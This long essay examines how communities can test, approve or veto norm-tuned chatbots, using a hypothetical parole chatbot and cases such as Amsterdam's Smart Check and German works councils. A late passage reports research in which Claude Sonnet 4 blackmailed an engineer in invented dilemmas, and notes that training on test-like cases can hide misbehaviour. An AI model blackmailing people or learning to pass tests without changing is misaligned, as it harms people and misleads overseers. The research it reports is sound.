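The first and third votes get almost the same group-aware consensus, although 45% of the smaller group rejects the model in one and only 30% in the other. This is because the measure multiplies the groups' approval rates, so a high rate in one group can offset a low rate in another. Dong and colleagues instead use the lowest group's approval rate, which would give 0.55 and 0.70. In their data the two measures mostly moved together, so the choice may matter little when ranking hundreds of statements. For a single decision, requiring a minimum approval rate in every group seems better, because it is easier for members to understand and prevents this offsetting.

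All these rules count people equally within a group, regardless of how much they have at stake. A minority veto on named norms gives extra weight to those who would suffer most from a breach. For example, the Second Life Project could decide in advance that members on parole may reject the model if at least two-thirds of them find that it has broken the parole norm more often than the plan allows. Disliking the chatbot's tone would not be grounds for a veto.

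The argument against a veto is that rejecting a model can also hurt people. If six people block a chatbot that would have helped hundreds, those hundreds go back to ChatGPT, which wasn't trained on the parole norm. With six voters, two-thirds is four people, so one person's mistake could decide the vote. Both problems are good grounds for keeping the list of protected norms short and requiring written reasons for a veto, but a veto is still worth having, because without one, people who could go to prison over a bad answer can be outvoted by people who don't face that risk.

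### Who defines the groups?

The result of any rule that counts groups depends on how someone divides the community. If 80% of every group accepts a model, group-aware consensus is 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. In the earlier example, splitting the group of 600 into two groups of 300, each with 90% acceptance, would lower the score from 0.495 to 0.446 without anyone changing their mind. A developer who wanted a high score would therefore prefer fewer groups, and an opponent of the model would prefer more.

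Taking the k-th root of the product, where k is the number of groups, mostly removes this effect. If 80% of every group accepts the model, the result is 0.80 however many groups there are. With the plain product and a fixed cut-off, the test gets much harder to pass as groups are added. To reach 0.723, the effective cut-off for the American public's norms, two equally favourable groups would each need 85% approval, and five would each need about 94%.

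A panel of 24 that used Polis's version of the score could also accept a model unanimously and still miss the 0.723 cut-off. Polis, the online polling tool behind those norms, doesn't use the raw approval rate. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, its name for the same score, it can help to add 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, so that a group with few votes doesn't get an extreme estimate. This makes almost no difference to a group of 400. But if all six members of a group accept the model, the estimate is 7/8, or 0.875, and four such groups would score only 0.59.

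Polis groups people who vote alike. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and showed how much the groups depend on the software. The software looks for between two and five groups and, during a conversation, starts each new calculation from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations that could be compared, usually increasing. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct, but whether a model passes could depend on which set of groups is used.

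Clustering people by their votes on acceptance would be circular. The software would put most of the people who accept the model in one group and most of those who reject it in another, then report that one group was strongly opposed. Clustering people by their earlier votes on norms avoids this, but people who agree about free speech or politeness may have very different experiences of parole.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* advises that there is no one "right way" to find groups, and that they needn't come from an algorithm. For an acceptance test, the community should probably define groups by how the model could affect people, such as people on parole, people who have finished parole, and partners. It should define them before anyone sees an output and let members say which group they belong to. Whoever writes the list of groups has some control over the result,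 so the community also needs a procedure for people who think the list leaves them out.

### How a deliberative review panel works

A panel can discuss the cases its members disagree on before it applies its decision rule. Schaekermann and colleagues tested a procedure close to the one a community would need, which a panel could adapt to the parole chatbot.

Members first judge the outputs individually, each recording a verdict, how confident they are and a short reason. They don't see each other's verdicts, so whoever speaks first can't influence the first count.

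The organisers then pick out the split cases and share the members' reasons without names. For the late-night text, one member might have written that the reply skips the lawyer, and another that an hour is too short to find one. Members often split over many outputs for the same reason, so the organisers should group the cases. Discussing thirty split outputs for ten minutes each would take five hours, but they may raise only four or five questions. The organisers should also include a few outputs that everyone passed, because three readers could all have missed that the parole department pays the therapist.

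In the discussion, a facilitator asks what each side thinks the norm is for and what fact would change their minds. Members who haven't spoken go first. If the sides disagree about a fact, such as whether a public defender answers calls at night, someone can look it up. The facilitator shouldn't work for the developer or push for agreement.

Members then vote again in private. Schaekermann and colleagues gave their workers a third option, "irresolvable", and hid the new votes until everyone had finished. A community panel could use the same option for outputs that seem pointless to discuss further. The decision rule must state in advance how to count these outputs, or the organisers could choose whichever method gave the result they wanted. The safest choice is to keep them in the total and report the breach rate twice, once counting them as breaches and once not. If the model passes both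 ways, the disputes don't affect the decision.

The panel ends by writing a majority report and, if anyone dissents, a minority report. Each should give the number of supporters, the groups they belong to, the outputs they relied on and their reasons. The minority should also say what change would satisfy it, since a request such as "don't tell users to confide in their families unless they ask" is more useful to a developer than a count of ten objections. The reports should include the first and second votes so readers can see what the discussion changed.

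### What discussion does to verdicts

Discussion can correct mistakes. Schaekermann and colleagues recruited 316 workers and put them in groups of three, each with one dissenter. On sentences with a known right answer, individual workers were more accurate after discussion. Workers in two comparison groups reconsidered their answers without discussion and did not improve significantly, even when they could see that others disagreed. These comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a small improvement. The result supports discussing the split cases rather than just showing members the tally and asking them to vote again.

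The same experiment found no clear sign of conformity. When two workers disagreed with one, the original majority prevailed in about half the cases. The rest include cases that stayed unresolved, so the lone dissenters did not win all of them. The workers were strangers using pseudonyms, and people who will meet again at the next support group may find it harder to keep disagreeing with the majority.

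Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, found that online juries were pulled towards the majority's view. They reconvened the same juries on similar cases, under new pseudonyms so that members didn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion reinforced the majority's original opinion. A panel could therefore reach the same verdict twice because the same people were in the majority both times.

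Another risk is that some members will have more say than others, though the evidence is mixed. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked small groups to agree on how acceptable various controversial actions were. Members with moderate views and high confidence influenced the consensus. That may help a group to compromise, but people who are sure of a middle position aren't necessarily the ones who know most about a parole hearing. In the study by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups in which some members wrote much more than others were more likely to agree and, when they agreed, more likely to be right. Perhaps the talkative members had spotted a detail in the text that the others had missed. A dispute over values has no such detail, and the same pattern might only mean that quieter members gave up. The workers in that study could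 also earn a bonus if their whole group chose the correct answer, but a community shouldn't pay its panel for agreeing.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that the support people expressed during a discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinions later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were new. Encouragingly, this suggests that people respond to reasons, although a view that nobody voices can't benefit. *Beyond Polarization* also examines whether discussion changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in the same direction. Totals can't show this. If a panel splits 12 to 12 both before and after discussion, nobody may have moved, or six people may have switched sides in each direction.

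Two panels can disagree even after the same preparation, as citizens' juries on AI have shown. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Over five days, both heard the same presentations, discussed the same four uses of AI and voted anonymously. For each use, jurors chose between three systems. The most accurate gave no explanation of its decisions, the least accurate gave a full explanation, and the third was in between. The juries largely agreed about diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, where 31 and 33 of the 36 jurors, respectively, chose the most accurate system.

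For recruitment, however, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the one in between. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50, but it was the only one of four comparisons that stood out, so chance could still explain it. Either way, a second panel might not reach the same verdict on a contested question. A community that can afford it should run two separate panels and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the question is still open.

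The report on these juries gives no votes from before the discussion, so readers can't tell whether the five days changed anyone's mind. Other projects have used designs that could detect such changes. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, Meta's forum on generative AI recorded the views of 1,545 people in four countries before and after they deliberated about chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, compared 202 American participants with a control group of 273. Both events concerned policy, and neither asked people to judge a model's outputs against norms they had written. A review panel could make a similar comparison with little extra work by having some members judge the split cases again before discussing them. If they change as many verdicts as the others do after discussion, the discussion probably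 wasn't the cause.

### Settled, contested and underdetermined norms

Some disagreements will survive any procedure. In their proposal for "living constitutions", Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording them in the text instead of choosing a winner and deleting the other view. A deliberative body would mark each norm with one of three labels:

- **Settled:** members have agreed on the wording, without material objection. Most norms should have this label.
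- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after discussion. The document contains a primary version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why.
- **Underdetermined:** the document deliberately leaves the matter open until someone knows where and how the model will be used.

Parole conditions, for example, differ between American states. A norm about travel could be too general to determine the right answer, in which case the chatbot has to find out which state's rules apply before it responds.

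A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after people have the relevant information, belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The dispute over telling families about a relapse might meet all three conditions. A disagreement about whether public defenders answer the phone at night would not, because evidence could settle it.

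A small panel will often struggle with the second test. Suppose five of the six members on parole object to an answer, along with three of the other 18. The objection clearly comes mainly from people on parole. If instead three of the six and five of the 18 object, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30% of the time. The panel could then ask more people on parole. It should also keep a lone member's objection on file, because she may be the only one present who has been through a violation hearing.

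Beltoft and colleagues want the body that writes the primary version to write the minority versions too, because they expect a separate body to draft them less well. This protects the quality of the wording, but a hostile majority could misstate the minority's view, so the text should at least require the dissenters' approval. Outsiders can also use the record to check for capture, for example by seeing whether members on parole are in the minority in every revision.

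The researchers simulated such a process to test whether bad-faith participants could wreck it. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens propose norms and challenge existing ones, and a committee of 50 decides. Half the seats belong to the model's developers, and a lottery fills the rest with citizens. Honest committee members recognise whether a norm is harmful 85% of the time, while bad actors nearly always vote for the harmful ones. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the adopted norms are harmless.

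When bad actors tried to insert harmful norms, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as those actors made up no more than 55% of citizens. When they flooded the committee with false claims that norms were contested, the limit was 80%. Flooding did harm by keeping genuine proposals and complaints waiting in a queue. The committee fell behind even with no bad actors. On average, 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had been added to the document.

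The 55% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every developer is honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith and mixed the two attacks, the median share of harmless norms was 100% if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% if they held half, and zero if they held a quarter or none. Under the simulation's voting assumptions, a committee made up only of citizens would tend to adopt harmful norms once bad actors held about 44% of its seats. Assuming that developers are honest is close to backwards for an acceptance test, because the developer has the most to gain from approval. Giving developers most of the seats would protect the process from hostile citizens, but it would do so by taking the decision away from all citizens.

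The bad actors in the simulation also act independently, whereas real campaigners would coordinate. The simulation has no separate constituencies, so it can't show whether a majority would refuse to recognise a minority's objection. It treats every norm as either harmful or harmless. No model was trained on the resulting documents, so it is still unknown how a model would behave under a contested norm.

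### Testing a model under a contested norm

Beltoft and colleagues list three things a model could do when a norm is contested. It could present the range of reasonable positions, follow the primary version by default while allowing the minority version in suitable settings, or decline to decide and refer the user to a person. They leave the choice to the people who train and deploy the model. The community has to make that choice before an acceptance test, or the panel won't know what to count as a breach.

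If the chatbot presents both positions on telling one's family about a relapse, members on parole should judge whether it states their view fairly, and partners should do the same for theirs. Neither group is a good judge of whether the other's view is stated fairly. The whole panel should then judge whether the answer is still useful. A user with time to think may welcome two views, but one whose partner is at the door may need a sentence he can say.

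If the model has a default and an alternative setting, the panel has to test each one separately. It can run the same prompts under both settings and ask each group to judge the version it supports. If the answers hardly differ, the minority has no separate version in practice. To provide both settings, the developer of a norm-tuned model might have to train a second version, or train one model to follow either version on request. The panel should also check who controls the setting. If the re-entry charity chooses it for everyone, members on parole may never see the version they asked for.

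Referring the user to a person is often right when the stakes are high, but a model can learn to do it too often. The panel should include ordinary questions about relapse that nobody disputes, such as where to find a meeting, and count how many of those the chatbot also refers to a person. Someone should also check where the referrals lead. The model has not avoided the dispute if it sends a user at eleven at night to an office that opens at nine, or to a therapist paid by the parole department.

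## Can the community refuse the model?

A panel can test a model carefully and still have no say over whether it is used. Suppose the Second Life Project's panel finds seven breaches in 150 outputs, four more than its rule allows, and votes to reject the parole chatbot. If the developer has promised only to listen, it can release the chatbot anyway. A panel has the authority to reject a model only if whoever controls the model recognised, before the test, the panel's power to stop the release or set conditions on it.

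### From advice to control

The table lists the forms a community's power can take, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who must agree before release | What can make it enforceable | How a developer can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The developer | Nothing except publicity | Act on the cheap suggestions and ignore the rest |
| Duty to reply | The developer, after giving reasons | A contract, charter or statute with a deadline | Send a vague reply, or reply after the release |
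| Condition on release | The developer and whoever certifies that the model meets the condition | A procurement term that withholds payment, or a statute | Call the release a pilot, or persuade the buyer to waive the condition |
| Veto | The developer and the community | A contract, licence or statute that a court will enforce | Change the model after the vote, or offer it through another channel |
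| Control of the weights or servers | The community | Ownership, and sole possession of the passwords | Train a similar model and run it elsewhere |

Neither an advisory role for the community nor a duty on the developer to reply lets the community reject a model, because the developer still makes the decision. A duty to reply is still useful, since a developer that has to explain in writing why it is releasing a chatbot that tells people to confess to their parole officers may find it easier to fix the chatbot.

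The value of an acceptance condition depends on who can waive it. Suppose a re-entry charity buys the chatbot under a contract that withholds 40% of the price until the panel accepts it. This gives the developer a good reason to satisfy the panel. But only the charity and the developer signed the contract, so they can agree to drop the clause if both are in a hurry. The community is safer if its own organisation also signs, or if the contract lets the community enforce the clause.

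A licence constrains the developer only if the developer needs something the community owns. Copyright generally protects wording, not ideas, so a developer without permission to use a list of norms could rewrite the norms in other words. Recordings and example answers are harder to replace.

A veto should explicitly cover every later version that the developer offers to the same people, except for minor fixes. If it covers only version 2, the developer can make small changes and release version 2.1. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the community must vote first, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

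Owning the weights avoids most of these problems, but the community then has to pay for servers and find someone to maintain them. If it rents the servers from the developer, the developer can switch them off.

### OpenAI and the public's disagreements

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), the public could only advise. About 1,000 people ranked answers in the same format as in CoVal's first study, without reading the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Researchers had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants'.

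The crowd's rankings agreed with the Spec's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a language model drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes, and a language model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The company then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

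OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not adopting every proposal. Participants judged one prompt at a time, so someone who liked a persuasive political message was probably not thinking about a million such messages, each aimed at a different voter. But the company could have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again. It did not even check with them that the final proposals matched what they had meant, which it acknowledges as a limitation. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

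The participants therefore gave advice, and OpenAI partly replied to it in its published account. The company had not committed to following the advice or explaining its decisions.

### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Three institutions have more experience of judging automated systems: a welfare advisory council in Amsterdam, works councils in Germany, and the group that approves bots on Wikipedia. Their experience is evidence of how a community can refuse a system, but not of how well it can judge a model against its own norms, because none of them tested a norm-tuned model.

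Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to score welfare applications and flag some for staff to investigate. The city consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), city staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the city should stop the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate.

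The city removed some variables that the council had objected to, including age, and continued the project. In May 2022 it found that the first version of its algorithm was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Staff changed the weights of cases in the training data until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In 2023 they ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the algorithm and found that it was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the project.

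Accounts of the pilot differ. In an article published by the Pulitzer Center, reporters from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the algorithm flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The project page on openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for the city's research, reports that the algorithm seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. According to both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use.

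The council got the outcome it wanted, but someone else made the decision, 20 months after the council asked for it. A veto in March 2022 would have kept those 1,600 applications out of the experiment. It might also have saved part of the roughly €500,000 the city estimates it spent, though the city had already spent some of it by then.

An early veto might have kept the city from discovering that its caseworkers' decisions were also biased. The city examined those decisions while training Smart Check and found bias against women and Dutch nationals. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the model, because its members feared another scandal like the ones in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, was not surprised by the caseworkers' bias and said the council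 had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

### Permission from Indigenous communities

Some developers voluntarily give a community a veto. Since 2022, researchers at IBM and the University of São Paulo have worked with Indigenous communities in Brazil on translators and writing tools for endangered languages. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin et al., 2024) sets out the project's rules. The researchers don't release the data or the models, even to other AI researchers. They test or deploy a prototype only with the community's express permission, because the prototype might produce inappropriate or offensive language. They also tell the community which models exist and what is wrong with them.

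One of these communities, Tenondé Porã, is on the outskirts of São Paulo and speaks Guarani Mbya, a language with about 6,000 speakers in Brazil. It invited the researchers to its school, where students tried prototypes in weekly two-hour workshops and discussed how to change them. The researchers made the translator by fine-tuning an existing German-English one on dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales. This changed the model's weights, but the training material was language data, not norms about behaviour.

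The community can use this veto unusually early, to refuse even a test. But the veto depends on the researchers' ethical practice, and they control the release of the models. If a new manager wanted to publish a model, the community would need a contract or a property right to stop it. Pinhanez and colleagues cite the Kaitiakitanga licence, which members of the Māori language community proposed for their data, as one attempt to create such new agreements.

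### Works councils and monitoring technology

German employees can elect a works council to represent them, and section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use such devices.

The courts disagree about how far such a right should reach. GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates* explains that the Federal Labour Court applies it to any system capable of storing performance data, whatever the employer intends to do with the data. The Federal Administrative Court interprets a nearly identical rule for public employees more narrowly, applying it only when monitoring by the system puts staff under actual pressure.

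A works council can go to court to defend this right. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) describes injunctions that would stop an employer from introducing an AI monitoring tool, or suspend one already in use, until the employer completes the co-determination process. A court may also decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system.

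The Act also gives a works council several things a review panel would need. The employer must supply the documents the council needs for its work. When the council has to assess AI, the law presumes it needs an expert, and the employer pays for one. The employer may not penalise members for their council work, and in return they must keep the employer's trade secrets. People on parole who judge a chatbot would need similar protection from anyone who can affect their supervision.

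This right is weaker than a veto. If the employer and the council can't agree, either side can turn to a conciliation committee, whose decision takes the place of an agreement. The employer therefore can't simply ignore the council, but it can introduce a system the council still opposes if the committee allows it. Austrian law is stricter for monitoring systems that affect human dignity. Using one without a works agreement is illegal, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023).

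Employers can sometimes avoid the right. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe a medical technology company that let its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts and at their own expense. Its works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an injunction and lost in January 2024. As Bird & Bird explain, the court saw no risk of surveillance in this arrangement, and so no breach of the council's rights. A developer could try to avoid a community's veto in a similar way, by withdrawing the official chatbot and telling users how to set up the same model themselves.

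The rule on monitoring also protects employees only from being watched, so a council couldn't use it to reject a chatbot for giving bad advice. The right has little effect without an organised body to exercise it. In September 2026, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* reported that only 7% of German establishments have a works council, and that works councils represent one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

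### Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group

Wikipedia's volunteers can refuse a bot because they can block its account. The site's bot policy requires an operator to get approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, whose members have experience of writing and running bots. The operator describes the task and shows that other editors want it done, and anyone can comment. A member of the group then usually approves a short trial, during which the operator has to check the bot's edits and repair its mistakes. Afterwards the group approves the task, extends the trial or turns the bot down.

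Two requests show how this works. In *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024), an editor alerted people who deal with copyright problems, and a member of the group allowed a 30-day trial and asked for a report at the end. In *Bots/Requests for approval/Arjunaraocbot* (2024), an editor pointed out that the operator had already run the bot without approval and that it had left several articles without a category. The group refused the request as "too vague and open-ended".

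If an operator ignores a refusal, any administrator can block the bot. The operator still owns the code and can run it anywhere else, but can't use it to edit Wikipedia. This suggests that a community may not need to own a model's weights to refuse it, if the community controls where people use it. For example, an online support forum for people on parole could let a chatbot post only through an account that the forum's members can suspend, though the forum couldn't stop the developer from offering the chatbot elsewhere.

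A bot's operator must request approval again for a new task, but not for a small fix. The same rule would be a sensible way to decide when a panel should vote again. Editors can also ask for a review of an approved bot, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval.

The process is looser than an acceptance test. The group sets the length and terms of each trial case by case, and there is no general limit on how many bad edits a bot may make. The policy also exempts formal work by the developers of MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia runs on, so an automated feature they build into the site doesn't need the group's approval.

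### Objections to a veto

**The panel may approve a model that harms other people.** Members on parole might like a chatbot that helps users send an apology to someone who has a court order against them, but that person could find the message terrifying. The panel only has a veto, however, so even if it approves the model, the developer still has to obey the law and run its own safety tests, and can still decide not to release it. German works councils have a roughly similar power. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that the Federal Labour Court regards co-determination over monitoring technology as a right of defence. If an employer decides to record working hours electronically, for example, the council has a say in how. The danger is that a developer will present the panel's approval as proof that the model is safe for everyone.

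**A faction may take over the panel.** A panel with a veto is a more tempting target than an advisory one, and a minority can be enough to use the veto. If a panel of 24 needs a two-thirds majority to approve a model, nine members can block it.

Wikipedia has had trouble with both closed and open membership in its Bot Approvals Group. According to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), editors complained that the group chose its own members and had built up a bureaucracy. The group then let anyone with the right experience join. That trial ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member rushed through approval of a bot that broke the rules. Under the later policy, candidates must advertise their nominations on several noticeboards, and an uninvolved, experienced user decides the result after seven days of discussion. A review panel drawn by lot for a single test would be harder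 to capture, since nobody would know in advance whom to recruit.

Members may also block a system just to show that they can. The law firm Luther complains that some works councils obstruct software on principle and exercise their rights for the sake of exercising them. Even if this is rare, it is another reason to require written reasons for a refusal, which a panel that has found seven breaches can easily give.

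Developers remain legally responsible for the model, so they can fairly object to sharing control with people who aren't. This is a strong argument against letting a panel force a release, but a weak one against letting it refuse, because an unreleased model can't give anyone bad advice. Wikipedia has no difficulty separating approval from responsibility. The group decides whether a bot may run, and the operator is responsible for repairing any damage.

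The objection is stronger once a model is in use. If the parole chatbot starts revealing users' messages to strangers, the developer has to be able to fix it or shut it down immediately, without waiting for the 24-person panel to meet. The panel can review the change afterwards.

**Refusal may leave people with something worse.** When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the algorithm, told reporters that stopping was also a decision to return to that process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

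One answer is to make the comparison part of the test. A panel could judge the chatbot's answers alongside those that users would otherwise get, whether from ChatGPT or from a busy caseworker, and its rule could let it accept a model that is flawed but clearly better than the alternative. This would not settle every case, because some objections are not about accuracy. The Participation Council objected to using people's data in this way at all, and a lower error rate would not have met that objection. A community may reasonably refuse a system that performs better than the current one if the new system also introduces a new kind of intrusion.

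The consequences of refusal also depend on whether people have to use the model. Members of CIP's groups could ignore their chatbots, but someone whose parole officer requires her to use one can't, so she needs the panel's veto more.

**A panel without power may make a decision look legitimate.** People who want communities to have more control raise this objection. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them real power over the decision or acting on what they say. On its project page, Amsterdam says citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing Smart Check, even though the citizens involved had asked the city to stop.

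The council's advice got several variables removed, and city councillors later raised similar concerns. But these gains also improved a system that the council's own members didn't want. After six months, they stopped working with the developers, which was the only form of refusal they controlled.

Even a binding vote can leave a community with little control over a model or benefit from it. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine a Vietnamese activist called Thuy whom a company pays once to label photographs of her culture. The company then charges her community for the improved image generator, and textbook publishers use it instead of hiring Vietnamese people. The case is invented, and Dalal and colleagues don't argue against participation, but it shows that a vote on release doesn't determine who profits from the model or what else they may do with it. A panel that wants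 control over later uses has to negotiate for it before voting, because the developer has less reason to agree afterwards.

An advisory panel can at least protect its reputation. Its members could insist on publishing their verdict in their own words, and on a rule that the developer must give the result of the vote whenever it mentions the panel.

### How far each side would limit the community's power

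Supporters of community control accept some limits. Mushkani and colleagues want communities to help set an AI system's aims and decide which risks are acceptable, but recognise that technical oversight and legal accountability may restrict participation in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. Wikipedia's group can refuse a bot but has no authority over the operator's other behaviour. Under the German Act, a works council can't interfere in the management of the business on its own.

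Those who worry about delay accept that the people affected should have some say. The German employers' association wants to restrict co-determination, but its president, Rainer Dulger, told reporters that works councils should still represent employees' interests. OpenAI says public input is valuable for every level of its rules, though it keeps the final decision.

A limited veto could satisfy much of this. It would apply only to the model's use in that community, and the panel would have to give reasons from an agreed list by a deadline. The developer could make emergency repairs, and the panel's approval would not exempt the developer from the law. The developer would give up very little by accepting these terms, since it could still sell the model to everyone else.

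The two sides are further apart on what should happen during a dispute. The employers' association wants companies to be able to go ahead provisionally in urgent cases, without the council's consent or a ruling from the conciliation committee. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that German unions and employers agreed in December on a joint position about the opportunities of AI, but not on the role of co-determination. A company may lose orders while it waits for permission to use new software. Releasing the parole chatbot during a dispute could be worse than waiting, because a later ruling in the panel's favour wouldn't help a user who had already followed the chatbot's advice and confessed to her parole officer.

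## What follows a rejection or an approval?

After a panel votes to reject a model, the developer still needs to know what to repair. Suppose the panel that judged 150 of the parole chatbot's outputs found fault with 12. Members judged separately whether each output followed the norms and whether it was acceptable, so they can sort the 12 by the repair each needs. The first three rows of the table cover those outputs, and the last two cover problems that might appear later.

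| What the panel found | Remedy | Who should choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Three replies broke a clear norm and were unacceptable | More or better training data | The developer |
| Four replies broke a norm's wording, but members approved of them | A reworded norm | The norm authors, after reading the panel's reasons |
| Five replies followed every norm, but members found them unacceptable | A new norm | The wider community |
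| Replies about violation hearings kept failing after two repairs | A narrower use | The panel and the developer together |
| Members object to who can read their messages, whatever the chatbot replies | Withdrawal | The panel, if it has the authority to reject |

### Choosing the remedy

The developer's engineers know best how to retrain a model, but the developer shouldn't decide alone whether the model or the norm is at fault, because rewording a norm takes much less work than retraining. If the chatbot keeps sending people to their parole officers, the developer could propose a norm that allows it instead of fixing the model. The panel can guard against this by asking whether members would still want the new wording if the model could follow the old one.

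When OpenAI drew proposals from the public's rankings in 2025, it separated those that clarified ambiguous wording in the Model Spec from those that changed its principles. A community could let its panel approve clarifications and send changes of principle back to a vote. The panel should decide which is which, because adding "where practical" to the parole norm might look like a clarification yet excuse almost any answer.

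OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants. A developer can run a rough, inexpensive check before retraining a model by putting the new wording in the model's instructions and showing the panel its answers.

If a model is reliable only for some purposes, its use can be limited to those. In a doctoral thesis, Mushkani recommends such a limit where residents mostly gave neutral answers about a criterion, as they did for inclusivity in the Montreal images. Planners could still use such images to show where the benches would go, but not as evidence that a park would be inclusive. Similarly, the parole chatbot might answer questions about housing and refer those about hearings to a public defender. The panel would then have to test whether the chatbot avoids answering questions about hearings.

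There is little evidence on how projects handle withdrawal. In Mushkani's atlas, only 29 of the 131 projects have a recorded end year, although 79 are listed as active, so they wouldn't be expected to have one. At a minimum, the developer should tell users when the chatbot will close, where else they can get help and what will happen to their messages.

Whichever remedy is chosen, the panel should get a written reply to each of its 12 findings. The reply should give either the change, the version that contains it and the new answer to the same prompt, or the reason for making no change. Otherwise, members may assume that their verdicts went straight into the model. One participant in the Botender trial expected the bot to learn from votes on its replies, but found that it didn't. Kuo and colleagues did build useful feedback into the software, which posted a notice in the community's channel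 whenever a change went live and kept a full history of edits that members could compare.

### Why passing the old cases proves little

A developer needs to see the failures to repair them, so the panel can't keep its old prompts out of the retraining. The retrained model might pass all 150 prompts and still give the old advice to a user whose bus broke down on the way to a check-in, because none of the prompts described that situation.

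Anthropic had a similar problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically to achieve a goal in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it had behaved well, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour in the test from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%.

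But training on near copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on measures the researchers had held out. They call the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A different data set did better. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, so the conversations looked little like the test. They improved the test result as much as 28 times as many near copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

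*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the same idea by teaching small models three behaviours, including putting the final answer in a box. Training on the reason for a behaviour transferred better to new situations than training on examples alone.

For the parole chatbot, this suggests training on answers that explain why a therapist on the department's payroll may not be a safe person to confide in. The panel's written reasons would be good material. However, the method may not work as well for a community's norms, because they are very different from blackmail in an invented office.

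To check whether a repair worked, the panel needs new prompts of the same kind, drawn after the retraining by someone outside the developer. Organisers can also write close variants of each failure and withhold them from the developer. If the retrained model has no breaches on the old 150 prompts but seven on 150 new ones, it probably learned little from the repair beyond how to pass the old test.

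A developer can still pass by luck when the prompts are fresh. A model with a one-in-three chance of passing each time would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once if it were submitted three times unchanged. The panel should therefore limit the number of attempts and, before each resubmission, require the developer to describe what it has changed.

### When an approval should end

Since a verdict holds only for the version the panel tested and the users it considered, an approval should end if:

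- the developer switches to a new base model, which may interpret the same norms differently;
- the developer trains the model further, even for an unrelated purpose;
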